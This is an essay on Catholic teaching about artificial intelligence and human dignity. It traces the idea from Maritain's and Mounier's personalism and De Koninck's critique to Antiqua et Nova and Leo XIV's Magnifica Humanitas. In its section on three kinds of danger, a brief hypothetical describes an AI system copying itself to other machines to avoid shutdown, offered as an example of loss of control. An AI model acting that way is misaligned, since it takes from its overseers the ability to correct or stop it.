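# Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence in Catholic Teaching, from French Personalism to Leo XIV

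## The Church's documents on AI and what authority they carry

Since 2020 the Catholic Church has built up a body of teaching on artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it starts from the idea that every human being has a dignity that machines lack and no power may override. This idea is far older than computers, and it reached the Church's teaching on AI partly through personalism, particularly the work of the mid-twentieth-century French thinkers Jacques Maritain and Emmanuel Mounier. Personalism is a family of philosophies that make the person, free and formed in relation to others, the measure of social and political life.

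Three texts matter most. The Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020) is a short pledge that a Vatican academy promoted and technology companies signed. *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new", 2025) is a long note by two Vatican departments on how AI differs from human intelligence. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, a formal letter from the pope to the whole Church. The three do not carry equal authority for Catholics, though they are easy to quote together as "the Vatican's position on AI". Even within one document, some statements carry more authority than others.

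### Who speaks, and with what weight

The Church's teaching authority, which Catholics call the magisterium, belongs to the bishops and above all to the pope. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, described how it works in *Lumen Gentium* (1964). A pope teaches infallibly when he proclaims a doctrine of faith or morals by a definitive act. The bishops do so when they agree, together with him, that Catholics must hold a position definitively. Neither the popes nor their departments have issued any such definitive teaching on AI. Most papal teaching is ordinary, but the Council still asked Catholics to give it a "religious submission of mind and will". It told them to judge how firmly a pope means something by the kind of document he chose, how often he repeats the point and how he puts it.

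*Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction from the Vatican's doctrinal office, works out the lower grades of Church teaching. Catholics owe the assent of faith to what the Church solemnly declares God has revealed. They must also firmly accept truths that the Church teaches definitively because of their close tie to revelation. Teaching without that definitive intention calls for religious submission, which the office thought could not be merely outward. The last grade covers interventions on questions still under discussion, which mix solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements". In a concession that matters a good deal for AI, the office acknowledged that some of these documents may have deficiencies, because bishops and their advisers have not always grasped a question in its full complexity, and often only time separates the lasting part from the rest.

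Ordinary teaching is still not optional. The doctrinal office rejected the view that only infallible statements bind, and it expected theologians with serious objections to take them to the Church's authorities rather than the press. But it allowed them to question the timing, form and even content of a document.

The Rome Call falls outside this scale. Its first signatories, on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life (a body of scholars who advise the Vatican on medicine and ethics), Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's ministry of innovation. In AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics*, Cory Andrew Labrecque, an academy member who was in the hall, explains that Church leaders initiated the text and submitted it to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval, but that it is not an official document even of the academy.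 Signatories promise to follow six principles, including transparency and privacy, but Catholics who have not signed owe the text no particular assent.

*Antiqua et Nova* has a different standing. Two Vatican departments issued it, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Pope Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. Under the 1990 instruction, a text from the doctrinal office shares in the pope's ordinary magisterium if he expressly approves it, as Francis did here.

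In an encyclical, the pope teaches in his own name. The National Catholic Register counts encyclicals among the most common forms of his ordinary magisterium, and Ascension Press' *A Complete Guide to Pope Leo's First Encyclical* tells Catholic readers to receive this one with "religious assent", the Catechism's phrase. Both the earlier note and the encyclical belong to ordinary teaching and call for the same kind of response, so the online commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* probably overstates the difference when it describes the move from note to encyclical as a leap to full magisterial weight. The encyclical does rank higher by the Council's tests, because the pope chose a more solemn form and speaks in it himself.

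Authority varies as much within a single document as it does between documents. Leo XIV's statement that human worth does not depend on ability or achievement repeats what the Council, John Paul II and Francis taught, and by the test of repetition it is about as firm as ordinary teaching gets. His statement that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them is a description of engineering, and he first warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. His call for adoption to sometimes be slower falls in between, because it is a pope's practical judgement and depends partly on facts. The same is true of the judgement in *Antiqua et Nova* that misuse by malicious people was a more pressing concern than AI's theoretical risks. A Catholic who thinks the facts looked different by late 2026 can question that ranking without questioning the doctrine of dignity.

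Leo XIV places his letter in the Church's social doctrine, the body of teaching on society, economy and politics that began with Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, and he makes modest claims for that doctrine. He describes it as a process of shared discernment that draws on the sciences and leaves the state's work to the state, not as a handbook of norms or a source of technical solutions. At the launch, he said more bluntly that the Church had no technical answers, Catholic News Service reports in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. He addresses the letter to Catholics, other Christians and everyone of goodwill. Readers outside the Church owe it no obedience, so it has to persuade them and the AI companies.

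### The sequence from 2020 to 2026

Francis returned to AI several times between the Rome Call and *Antiqua et Nova*, whose notes cite his messages and speeches. Aleteia (2026) dates AI's place among the themes of his successor's pontificate to the days after the election, when Leo XIV explained his choice of name to the cardinals. A year later Leo set up a commission to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) lists its members, who come from four dicasteries and three pontifical academies. They share information, and their remit includes policies for the use of AI inside the Holy See. The commission is not a new teaching authority. It first met in June, according to the same dicastery's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026).

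| Date | Event | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2020 | Church, company and government representatives sign the Rome Call | Voluntary pledge |
| 1 January 2024 | Francis devotes his World Day of Peace message to AI | Papal message |
| 24 January 2024 | Francis writes on AI and "wisdom of heart" for the World Day of Social Communications | Papal message |
| 8 April 2024 | The doctrinal office issues *Dignitas Infinita*, on human dignity | Declaration |
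| 14 June 2024 | Francis addresses the G7 leaders' session on AI in Italy | Papal speech |
| 28 January 2025 | Two dicasteries issue *Antiqua et Nova* | Doctrinal note with papal approval |
| 10 May 2025 | Leo XIV explains his choice of name to the cardinals | Papal speech |
| 16 May 2026 | The Vatican announces the AI commission | Administrative act |
| 25 May 2026 | Leo XIV presents *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May | Encyclical |
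| 17 June 2026 | The AI commission meets for the first time | Administrative meeting |

### The principles the documents apply

The Church's principles for AI come from its earlier social teaching. The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004) has a chapter on the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity and solidarity. Leo XIV restates these principles in a chapter that uses digital examples and adds social justice to the list. Human dignity is the foundation for all of them. The Vatican's *Social Doctrine of the Church* page now offers his chapter alongside the *Compendium*.

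Leo XIV distinguishes several senses of "dignity". Moral dignity varies with a person's choices, social dignity with their living conditions, and existential dignity with their own sense of worth. Ontological dignity is the worth a human being has simply by existing, and no failure, disability or act can reduce it. Suppose a city allocates home care using software that ranks applicants by their likely productivity. By Leo's reasoning, the design itself is wrong, even if no official misuses it, because the ranking treats some lives as worth less than others.

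The common good is the set of social conditions that let persons and groups reach their fulfilment. Because it is shared, it is not the sum of private benefits. This is why Leo XIV objects when a few companies hold most of the data and computing power behind AI. Each customer may be happy with the service while their society loses its say over a technology it depends on.

The universal destination of goods is the Church's teaching that God gave the goods of the earth to everyone. Private property is legitimate, but it comes second to that purpose. Leo XIV extends the principle to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. In one of his examples, outsiders collect health data from a poor region in the name of aid or research and use it to train predictive models. This gives them power over who will receive medicines and investment, and the people whom the data describe have no part in the decision.

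Subsidiarity is the principle that higher authorities should support smaller communities and not take over what those communities can do themselves. Pius XI gave it systematic form in 1931, and Catholics have mostly invoked it against an overreaching state. Leo XIV applies it to technology companies, which in his view now occupy the highest level in digital life. It would apply, for example, to a school that has to accept a company's tutoring software with no say in what the software teaches or records. The principle also requires states and international bodies to act where smaller communities cannot protect themselves, and this duty matters more as the danger grows.

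Solidarity means recognizing that people depend on one another and acting accordingly. For Leo XIV it is also a virtue, a settled determination to seek the common good. His AI example is the hidden and often exploited workers who keep algorithmic systems running. People who use a chatbot have obligations to the workers who sorted violent images to make it safe. He also extends solidarity to future generations.

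### Three kinds of danger

Public argument about AI tends to lump together dangers that work differently. One of these is present harm to persons. For example, a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because people with her address and work history have defaulted before. The clerk cannot explain the score, and nobody has the authority to change it. Leo XIV has such decisions about credit, jobs and public services in mind when he warns that exclusion can hide behind an appearance of objectivity. The software may be working as the bank intended. It harms applicants one at a time, though it may harm a great many.

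A different kind of catastrophe could come from people using AI. A small group that wants to kill on a huge scale might ask an AI system to help it make a pathogen, and the danger is that the system would obey. Or a government might let software speed up its military decisions so much that a false alarm leads to war. Either could cause mass death or even the end of humanity, but human malice or recklessness would still be driving it.

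Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a company might put an AI system in charge of its computer networks and give it a target. If the system worked out that a shutdown would keep it from meeting the target, it could copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running after the engineers tried to switch it off. The two dicasteries touched on this possibility in *Antiqua et Nova*, writing that human control over AI may diminish as models become more capable of learning independently.

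The borders are not always sharp. A weapon that chooses its own targets and kills the people its commanders want dead is an instrument of human violence. If the same weapon attacks other people and does not stop when ordered to, its commanders have lost control of it. The size of an incident does not determine which kind it is, since a loss of control could begin in a single company's network.

Still, the remedies differ. The loan applicant needs an explanation, an appeal and a named person who answers for the decision. Governments can use laws, treaties and policing against mass killing with AI, all of which act on people. Much less can be done after a loss of control, so developers and governments have a duty to act beforehand, when they must rely on uncertain forecasts to decide what to build and how to test it. A moral teaching about persons and their responsibilities clearly applies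 to the bank and the would-be poisoner. How far it applies to the engineers is harder to judge, because they may have meant no harm and may not know how their system will behave. For which of the three dangers does the Church's teaching give people principles to act on, and not only a warning?

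## Maritain and Mounier on the person, 1930s to 1950

The dangers that a teaching about persons can cover depend first on its idea of a person. Maritain and Mounier, both Catholics, developed influential ideas of the person in the 1930s and 1940s, while liberal capitalism was in crisis and communists and fascists were competing to replace it. Maritain (1882–1973) was a philosopher in the tradition of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, and he defined his terms carefully. Mounier (1905–1950) edited a journal and called for a revolution.

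Both Maritain and Mounier thought that calling a doctrine "personalist" did little to define it. In *The Person and the Common Good*, a 1946 essay that he expanded into a book the next year, Maritain counted at least a dozen personalist doctrines, some of which shared only the term "person". He thought a few leaned towards dictatorship and others towards anarchy, and he wanted a version that avoided both.

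### One human being, two aspects

Maritain starts from a puzzle in ordinary speech. Calling a man self-assertive is usually a criticism, but so is saying that he has no personality. Pascal wrote that the self is detestable, while Aquinas wrote that the person is the noblest thing in nature. Maritain argues that Pascal was talking about the human being as an individual and Aquinas about the human being as a person.

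For Maritain, individuality comes from matter. In the theory Aquinas adapted from Aristotle, a material thing consists of matter and a form that makes it the kind of thing it is. Two oaks have the same kind of form, but they are two trees because their matter occupies different places. Human beings are individuals in the same way. Each is a fragment of a species and a single point in a web of physical, ethnic and historical forces, and is subject to their laws. Being one individual also means not being any other, and Maritain connects this narrowness with the ego's habit of grasping things for itself.

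Maritain approaches personality through love. He rejects Pascal's claim that we never love a person, only qualities. Lovers never finish describing the beloved, he thinks, because they love a centre that lies deeper than any quality they could list. This centre can give itself to someone else, but only if it first possesses itself, which requires intellect and freedom. A person is therefore a whole that exists in its own right, acts from within, and reaches towards others through knowledge and love. Maritain holds that a person has this inner life because the soul is spiritual, and that the deepest layer of human dignity is the soul's likeness to God.

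Maritain's argument from love is suggestive but does not prove much. A sceptic could answer that no list of qualities exhausts lovers' attachment because they share a history. Maritain's case rests mainly on the doctrine of the spiritual soul. Readers who reject that doctrine can keep his observation about love, but they will need another explanation for it.

Maritain holds that a human being is wholly an individual and wholly a person, just as a painting is entirely a mixture of chemicals and entirely a work of art. People who confuse the two treat every impulse as self-fulfilment, while those who separate them try to kill the individual to free the person and end up destroying both. His use of "person" is not fully consistent. He writes that someone is "truly a person" only so far as the spirit governs the passions, which makes personhood an achievement, but elsewhere he treats it as a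 status that everyone has and nobody can forfeit. Only the second sense can protect an infant or a criminal, and he relies on it whenever he discusses what society may do to people.

### How a person belongs to society

According to Maritain, people live together for two reasons. As persons, they have something to give and seek others to know and love. As individuals, they need education and moral training as well as food and shelter. Society is therefore a whole made up of wholes, which gives its common good an unusual structure.

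Maritain says the common good of a human society has to "flow back" to its members for their own sake. A beehive also has a good of its own, which is to function well, but bees benefit from it only as parts that the hive has to keep in working order. A society's common good includes roads, schools and sound public finances, as well as just laws, friendship and the virtue in people's lives. It is not the sum of private goods, just as six, for Aristotle, is not the same as three plus three. It also has to be morally good, so a government that breaks a treaty damages its people's common good, even if they gain an advantage.

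Maritain tries to explain how a person can be part of society and also exceed it. Aquinas writes in one place that each person is related to the community as a part to the whole, and in another that nobody is ordered to the political community in all that they are and have. Maritain reconciles these seemingly contradictory statements with the example of a runner. The whole man runs, but because of his muscles and nerves, not his knowledge of astronomy. In the same way, the whole citizen belongs to political society, but not because of everything in him. Maritain thinks individualists deny the first half of this claim and totalitarians deny the second.

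His other example is a mathematician who learned mathematics in schools that the community maintained. The community can therefore ask her to teach, but it can never require her to hold "Aryan" or "Marxist-Leninist" mathematics to be true, because truth does not depend on the community. Conscience and the soul's relation to God are also independent of the community.

Maritain derives limits on society's power from this. In a just war a society may oblige its citizens to risk their lives, and persons have a duty in justice to take risks when the community is in danger. But society may not decree an innocent man's death for the good of the community. Maritain considers it a crime to kill someone because he is useless to society, or to doom a prisoner to die in a drug trial, even if the drug could save thousands. He wrote this within a year of the Nazi defeat, and he mentions the killing of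 people whom the regime considered a burden.

### What "integral" adds

Maritain held that the person's superiority to society extends beyond prayer and conscience to the parts of life that might otherwise be left to the state or the market. He had already ruled out a purely religious exemption ten years earlier in *Integral Humanism* (1936), which began as lectures in Spain. He understood humanism as the attempt to make people more fully human. Modern thinkers had attempted this by making man his own centre, but in his view they began by exalting human beings and ended by treating them as mere products of economics or instinct. An integral humanism would take in the whole human being, including the body, work and political life as well as the relation to God.

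Maritain extended the criticism to Christians, who he thought had left the defence of workers largely to socialists. He read Marxism partly as a protest against that failure. He wanted workers to share in the ownership and management of large firms and to hold something like a legal title to their jobs.

Maritain proposed a "new Christendom" in which believers and unbelievers would work together at the practical task of building a society of justice and friendship. He did not want to restore the Middle Ages, and the state would not impose the faith or act as the Church's instrument. The difficulty is that his own reason for the task is theological, so unbelievers who join in have to supply their own reasons for thinking that persons matter so much.

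### Mounier's person: embodied, in communication, committed

Mounier founded the journal *Esprit* in 1932, when he was 27. His targets, according to the University of Notre Dame Press, included capitalism, liberal democracy and the "bourgeois spirit" of French society, as well as Mussolini's attack on Abyssinia and the "holy war" of Franco's supporters. His *Manifesto* of 1936 gave the movement a programme. Its chapter *Principles of a Personalist Civilisation*, which circulates in English, sets the aim of enabling every individual to live as a person, with as much initiative, responsibility and spiritual life as possible. Mounier calls the person an absolute only in comparison with any material or social reality, and says nobody may treat the person as merely a part of a family, class, state or even of humanity.

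Mounier (1949), in *Le personnalisme*, a short summary of his thought, declines to define the person as one would an object. For him, the person is the only reality that we both know and make from within. In his example, one can study a neighbour's body, heredity and illnesses, and classify him as a civil servant, a Frenchman, a socialist or a Catholic. This helps in understanding the man and especially in making use of him. But Mounier compares such descriptions to photographs, a thousand of which would not add up to a man who walks, thinks and wills.

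Mounier holds that the person is embodied, and not a mind that happens to own a body, because the body exposes a person to the world and to other people. He therefore treats economics as a spiritual matter. He agrees with the Marxists that ending material misery would end a real form of alienation, but he denies that it would end every form, because people with enough to eat can still live without freedom or love.

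For Mounier, the person also exists in communication. An infant's first movements are towards others, and it discovers itself through them. To keep this up, he says, adults have to stop centring on themselves, see things from another's position, take on other people's troubles, give without calculating, and remain faithful. He therefore breaks with individualism, which he describes as a system of customs, feelings and institutions that organises people for isolation and self-defence. Personalism tries to undo the self-centredness that individualism encourages.

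Commitment is the third feature. Mounier holds that no cause is pure, so anyone who waits for a pure one will never act. He asks that an action change something outside us, form us, bring us closer to other people and enrich our values. He thinks a movement needs both politicians, who make arrangements and compromises, and prophets, who bear witness whatever the result.

Mounier's attack on collectivism follows from his account of the person. In a mass party or a nation in arms, people may feel intensely united, but they have handed their judgement over to the group and do not meet one another as persons. Fascism deliberately offered this kind of unity. Mounier respected Marxism more for its analysis of labour, but he thought it had no place for the inner life that would make liberation worth having.

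### Where they differ

Maritain helped Mounier start *Esprit*, and the two agreed on a good deal. Maritain described sound political life as both personalist and communal, and Mounier called for a revolution that would be both. Their deepest difference was over Thomism. Maritain derived his conclusions from Aquinas's metaphysics, so a critic can check each step, but his argument depends on premises that many people reject. Mounier drew on Marx, Kierkegaard and others as well as on Christian sources. He insisted that personalism was a philosophy but not a system, since free persons will always upset a finished system. Readers can accept his descriptions with fewer metaphysical commitments, but the descriptions are less useful when the claims of persons conflict.

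This difference shows in their politics. Maritain spent the war in exile in the United States, where he defended democracy on Christian grounds and developed a theory of rights. Mounier distrusted parliamentary democracy in the 1930s and went on publishing *Esprit* under the Vichy regime until it banned the journal in 1941. The regime later imprisoned him. After the war he sought common ground with the communists for several years. His readiness to commit himself to imperfect causes was part of his philosophy, which had few rules for deciding which ones to reject.

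Maritain and Mounier differ on technology more in emphasis than in principle. Maritain ranks the contemplation of truth above everything people make or do. He welcomes progress that frees people from what he calls the servitudes of nature, as long as it serves something higher. In *Man and the State*, in a passage that Crisis Magazine's *Rights Virtue and the Common Good* highlights, he contrasts political ideals and says the personalist finds the mark of human dignity in the power to make nature's goods serve human and spiritual ends. Mounier is more favourable to industry itself because he thinks persons have the task of humanising nature, and in a 1948 essay he treated the fear of machines as largely misplaced.

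### A worker dismissed by a score

Suppose a warehouse scores its workers each week on items picked per hour, idle minutes and errors, and software dismisses the lowest-ranked 2%. One of them is a fifty-year-old man who had slowed down because he was training a new colleague and doing the heavy lifting for another with a bad back. Maritain and Mounier would both say that he has been wronged in another way besides losing his wages.

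Maritain would not object to the measurement itself. He writes that the relations that make up the structure of society are a matter of justice, and that justice is impersonal because it is "measured on things" and does not favour anyone. An employer who pays for parcels may count them, and a fair count can protect a worker from a foreman's dislike. The wrong begins when the employer treats the count as a judgment of the man. The score is a list of qualities, and by Maritain's argument no such list reaches the person who has them. His phrase for what society keeps of its members, "always individualized but depersonalized", fits the score closely, because the score belongs to this worker alone yet makes him replaceable by anyone with a higher one.

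He would also ask who benefits from the ranking. If it raises output and none of the gain goes to the pickers, the employer is treating them like bees in a hive. This extends Maritain's theory a little, because he was writing about political society and says that lesser associations engage only part of a person's interests. But that limit weakens the firm's position, because an employer with a claim to only part of a man's life has taken the power to dispose of his livelihood. In the terms of *Integral Humanism*, the man also never held a title to his own work.

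Mounier would look first at how the decision was made. He writes that treating another person as a subject means accepting that one cannot finally classify him, and giving him credit for what he may still do. The ranking instead rests only on last month's figures, which describe the man's body from outside. They show that he moved slowly, but he knows from within that he was tired and carrying a colleague's load, and nobody asked him. They also count his help to the colleague, the most personal thing he did all week, as idle time.

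It is also unclear who is responsible for the dismissal. The manager can say that the system did it, and the firm that supplied the system can say that the manager chose the cut-off. Mounier's *Manifesto* demanded that personal responsibility come before anonymous organisation, and labour before capital. Mounier would not be satisfied if a kind manager reinstated this one man, because the arrangement that reduced workers to entries in a ranking would remain. He would expect the others in the warehouse to organise against it.

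Maritain's account is more useful for deciding what the employer may still do, and Mounier's for understanding why an appeal form would not be enough. Neither gives a court a way to decide how much weight a score may carry before it becomes a verdict on a person. The arguments also don't depend on software. A foreman with a stopwatch would at least have to see the worker he was sending home, but he could commit the same wrongs.

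### De Koninck's charge

The most serious contemporary objection came from another Thomist, Charles De Koninck, dean of philosophy at Laval University in Quebec. In 1943 he published a book on the common good "against the personalists". According to *The Common Good and its Primacy* (Petagine, 2023), De Koninck had not signed an appeal against totalitarianism that Maritain promoted in 1942, probably because it did not mention the primacy of the common good.

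De Koninck agreed that totalitarianism was vile. In *On the Primacy of the Common Good* (English version, 1997), he says that totalitarianism uses the common good as a pretext for enslaving people. But he did not think appealing to personal dignity was the remedy, since Marx had also exalted human dignity, to the point of denying God. He thought personalism was mistaken about what makes a good common.

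For De Koninck, a good is common when many can share it without dividing it. His *Letter On The Common Good* (1961) later contrasted the common good of a society with a loaf of bread, which leaves each person with a smaller piece when it is shared. Peace is a fair example of a common good, since one citizen's peace takes nothing from another's and nobody can have it alone. De Koninck argues that such a good is better for each member than any private good because it is also good for the others. He sees it as each member's own greatest good, not as something foreign for which individuals have to sacrifice their own good.

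For De Koninck, people who set the person above the common good therefore mistake it for a rival to their own good. He compares them to the fallen angels, who in the theological tradition he follows refused a happiness greater than their own because they would have had to share it. He says such people would form a society of tyrants, in which the strongest rules and the rest are frustrated. Personalism would then help to produce the regimes it opposes. In a related essay, *The Principle of the New Order* (1997), De Koninck argues that law, rights and liberty itself rest on the common good, not on the person and liberty.

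De Koninck also understood dignity differently. He held that rational creatures have dignity because they can knowingly reach the highest good, and that they can lose it by turning away from that good. He quoted Aquinas as saying that a bad man is worse than a beast.

De Koninck hardly named his opponents, but many readers thought of Maritain. I. T. Eschmann, a Dominican scholar in Toronto, replied on Maritain's behalf. His *In Defense of Jacques Maritain* (Eschmann, 1945) accused De Koninck of turning a limited truth into an unlimited one. Eschmann argued that the common good comes first only within the practical and political order. If the pope calls a monk away from contemplation to run a diocese, the monk should go because the need is urgent, not because the diocese is a higher good than his prayer.

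This rested on Eschmann's argument that people seek God because God is goodness itself, whereas "common good" properly describes God as the cause of goodness in others. He relied on Aquinas's remark that a single soul enjoying God would be happy even if it had no neighbour to love. If so, the highest human good is personal, and sharing it is an addition. Eschmann conceded that writers who stress the personal good can hardly avoid seeming to play down the common good, and that De Koninck's book would have been unobjectionable in principle if it had protested only against that.

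De Koninck (1945) answered the same year with *In Defence of Saint Thomas*, which was longer than the original book. He began by asking how two of his critics could both be right. Yves Simon, a follower of Maritain, had written that the doctrines under attack were monstrous and that Maritain held none of them, while Eschmann had defended the position under attack as Maritain's own. De Koninck then complained that Eschmann had passed over his definition of the common good and read him as though he meant the totalitarian one, the good of a collective that stands over its members. He maintained that a good is common first of all as an end that many can share, and that God is such an end.

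De Koninck had already dealt with the solitary soul in the book. Even if only one person enjoyed God, he wrote, that person would still be like a part before a good too great to be anyone's private possession. For him, it was enough that others could share that good, whether or not they existed.

### How much of the charge survives

De Koninck won the dispute with Eschmann. Petagine finds his answer impeccable as an argument, quotes the philosopher Ralph McInerny's verdict that he "demolished" Eschmann, and notes that nobody took up Eschmann's side again. But if a good that only one person enjoys can still count as common, as De Koninck's answer allows, then "common" no longer means that a community has it. Maritain's personal union with God and De Koninck's common good then begin to look like two names for the same thing. Maritain comes close to saying this at the end of his essay, where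 he calls the two goods identical in heaven.

The charge of putting private good first mostly fails against Maritain himself. He accepts that the community's good is higher than the individual's when both are of the same order. In his view, persons rise above political society as members of a higher community, not as owners of a private good. He even grants in a footnote that, in the order of nature, God wills each person for the order of the universe before willing the person for its own sake, which is consistent with De Koninck's position. Petagine sees substantial agreement between Maritain and De Koninck on the common good, with two remaining differences: Maritain kept his distinction between individual and person, and he continued to hold that the person as such is a whole and not a part.

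Mounier's position is easier to criticise than Maritain's, because his statement that nobody may treat a person as part of any whole, even humanity, lacks the qualifications that Maritain took from Aquinas. Taken literally, the statement makes it hard to explain why anyone should accept serious risk for others. Mounier clearly thought people should, and his account of communication calls for generosity rather than the defence of private good. But he describes this generosity without showing how it becomes an obligation.

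Maritain's position on dignity is safer than De Koninck's. Some of their disagreement is verbal, because the dignity that De Koninck thinks people can lose resembles what Leo XIV calls moral dignity. But De Koninck describes no other dignity that remains after this one is lost. He does not conclude that the state may kill the wicked or the useless, but his theory needs a further principle to rule that out. Maritain already has one, because he holds that the privilege of the person is inalienable. The dismissed worker needs a dignity of this kind, which does not depend on how well he has lived or how fast he picks.

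De Koninck adds an account of what people can lose together. In the warehouse, the scoring system penalized a man for helping, and the other workers also lost something, because cooperating there is now risky for anyone. None of them could have kept that good alone, and a complaint about one man's treatment would not cover it. Likewise, a threat to all of humanity threatens each person, but it also endangers goods that exist only while people hold them in common, including whatever earlier generations have handed on. Maritain's thought could accommodate this point. He thought the common good was becoming that of a world community, and he called existence the first condition of every other good, though not the highest good. But neither he nor Mounier developed the point, and a theory that begins with what society may do to a person needs a further argument to reach it.

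## How personalist dignity entered official teaching, 1948 to 2024

Leo XIII wrote in 1891 that no one may with impunity violate the human dignity "which God himself treats with great reverence", a sentence the Vatican quotes in a note to *Antiqua et Nova*. Maritain was eight years old at the time, and Mounier would not be born for another fourteen years. The popes therefore valued human dignity before the French personalists wrote about it, but the personalists may have taught them how to get from dignity to universal rights and why economic progress has to serve the whole human being.

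A borrowing is proved when a pope names his source or when records show who worked on a draft. Similar wording is much weaker evidence, because Maritain and the popes had all read the Bible and Aquinas.

### Maritain and the Universal Declaration

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, sent scholars and public figures a questionnaire on the philosophical basis of human rights. A UN commission was then drafting its declaration of rights. Maritain, by then France's ambassador to the Holy See, replied to the questionnaire. He had published a short book on human rights and natural law in 1942, and he wrote the introduction to a selection of the replies that UNESCO published in 1949.

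In his introduction, Maritain asks how people with violently opposed philosophies could agree on a list of rights. He repeats an answer from participants in one such discussion, who said they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. He thought that a Thomist and a Marxist could reach the same practical conclusions while justifying them differently, and that each could go on believing the other's justification was false. This was the idea of his "new Christendom" again, without calling it Christian. He also saw that such agreement was weak, because rights limit one another and people who rank them by different values will disagree again as soon as two rights conflict.

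UNESCO's inquiry had little effect on the Declaration, and the commission declined to circulate its findings. Maritain did more to explain the Declaration than to shape it. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer at the UN, wrote the first draft in 1947, working largely from existing constitutions and proposals, and the French jurist René Cassin reworked it. The phrase "dignity and worth of the human person" was already in the UN Charter of 1945. If personalism influenced the drafting at all, it was more likely through Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher on the commission who knew Thomist thought and insisted that the person comes before the state.

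The popes came to support the Declaration. John XXIII praised it in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), though he acknowledged that some people had objections, and he gave his own long list of rights. Leo XIV recalls that John Paul II called it a milestone for the human race, and Leo himself describes human rights as an expression of a dignity that people already have. But he does not think the question of why people have these rights can be left aside. Following Francis, he warns that once people stop looking for a foundation, those in power may take away rights that now seem untouchable, perhaps with the apparent consent of a frightened or manipulated population. Maritain's formula offers no protection against this, because the agreement depends on nobody asking why, and somebody powerful could end it by asking.

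### What the Council wrote

The bishops at the Second Vatican Council put the person at the centre of *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), their constitution on the Church in the modern world. Later popes have often returned to three of its sections. In section 22 the bishops wrote that the mystery of humanity becomes clear only in Christ. In section 24 they called human beings the only creatures on earth that God willed for their own sake, and said that people find themselves only by sincerely giving themselves. Section 26 covers human rights and the common good.

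Section 24 closely resembles French personalism, but the resemblance does not prove influence. Maritain also held that a person possesses himself in order to give himself away, and Mounier that an infant discovers itself through others. But Aquinas had already taught that God governs rational creatures for their own sake, and the Gospels teach that whoever loses his life will save it. Karol Wojtyła, then archbishop of Kraków and later John Paul II, took part in the drafting and had reached similar conclusions through his own work. Section 22 has a close French parallel, but it comes from the Jesuit Henri de Lubac, who wrote in 1938 that Christ completes the revelation of man to himself.

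In section 26 the bishops defined the common good as a set of social conditions, much as John XXIII had done four years earlier. This definition is narrower than Maritain's. Conditions are things people use, like roads and courts, but Maritain included friendship and virtue in the common good itself, and De Koninck thought of it as an end to share in. Leo XIV seems to notice the difference. He accepts the Council's definition as a starting point but denies that the common good is a mere list of conditions or institutions, and he adds that people can achieve it only together. He also calls it the social expression of the dignity that belongs to each person. Like Maritain, he explains the common good by starting with the person, an approach De Koninck would have disliked.

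Maritain's standing with Paul VI, who presided over the later sessions of the Council, is better documented. As a young priest, the future pope, Giovanni Battista Montini, translated Maritain's *Three Reformers* into Italian, and he knew him well during Maritain's years as ambassador. Paul VI had Maritain consulted before the last session, and Maritain replied with memoranda on several subjects, including religious freedom. When the Council closed on 8 December 1965, the pope handed Maritain its message to intellectuals. This shows that Paul VI admired and listened to Maritain, but not that Maritain was the source of any particular sentence in *Gaudium et Spes*.

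### Populorum Progressio and its notes

*Populorum Progressio* (1967), Paul VI's encyclical on the development of peoples, demonstrably borrows the word "integral" and the important idea behind it from Maritain. In section 42, the pope calls for a complete humanism that develops the whole of a person and every person, and he cites Maritain's *Integral Humanism* in a note. He also cites a later piece by Maritain in section 20, where he asks for thinkers who will search for a new humanism. The encyclical does not mention Mounier.

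Paul VI also quotes the economist Louis-Joseph Lebret, whom he calls an eminent specialist. Lebret refuses to separate economics from human realities and says that what counts is each person, each human group and humanity as a whole. A Dominican priest, he founded the research group Économie et Humanisme in 1941 and later advised governments in poor countries. He worked on the encyclical's early drafts and died in 1966, before it appeared.

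The formula "each man and the whole man" sets two tests for development. Suppose a government doubles national income by opening mines. If only the capital benefits, the government has failed to develop each person. It could pay every family well and still fail to develop the whole person, if the mines destroyed the villages and left the miners no time for their children, study or worship. Lebret's experience as a planner made the first test concrete, while the second is closer to Maritain's complaint about thinkers who reduce human beings to economics.

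Leo XIV makes integral human development the framework for judging digital technology, including AI. He cites sections 14, 17, 76 and 87 of *Populorum Progressio*. Section 14 contains the quotation from the economist Lebret. Leo does not cite sections 20 and 42, where Paul VI's notes name the philosopher Maritain. Maritain's idea is therefore present in the teaching on AI, but a reader who followed only Leo's references would not come across his name.

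In section 17 of Populorum Progressio, Paul VI argues that each person belongs to the whole human race, inherits the work of earlier generations, and so owes something to those who come later. Maritain and Mounier had left this idea undeveloped. Leo XIV builds it into his definition of development, which must open the future to subsequent generations. By this reasoning, endangering humanity's survival wrongs future generations as well as people alive today. The argument establishes a duty towards the future, but not how much a society should give up now to reduce a small chance of a very great loss.

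### Wojtyła's personalist norm

Wojtyła stated his personalist norm in *Love and Responsibility* (1960), a book on sexual ethics that grew out of his university lectures in Lublin. In its negative form, the norm is that a person is the kind of good that nobody may use as a mere means to an end. In its positive form, it is that love is the only adequate attitude towards a person. Wojtyła started from Kant's rule that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. He thought the rule was right but incomplete, because it covers only what people must avoid, not how they should treat one another.

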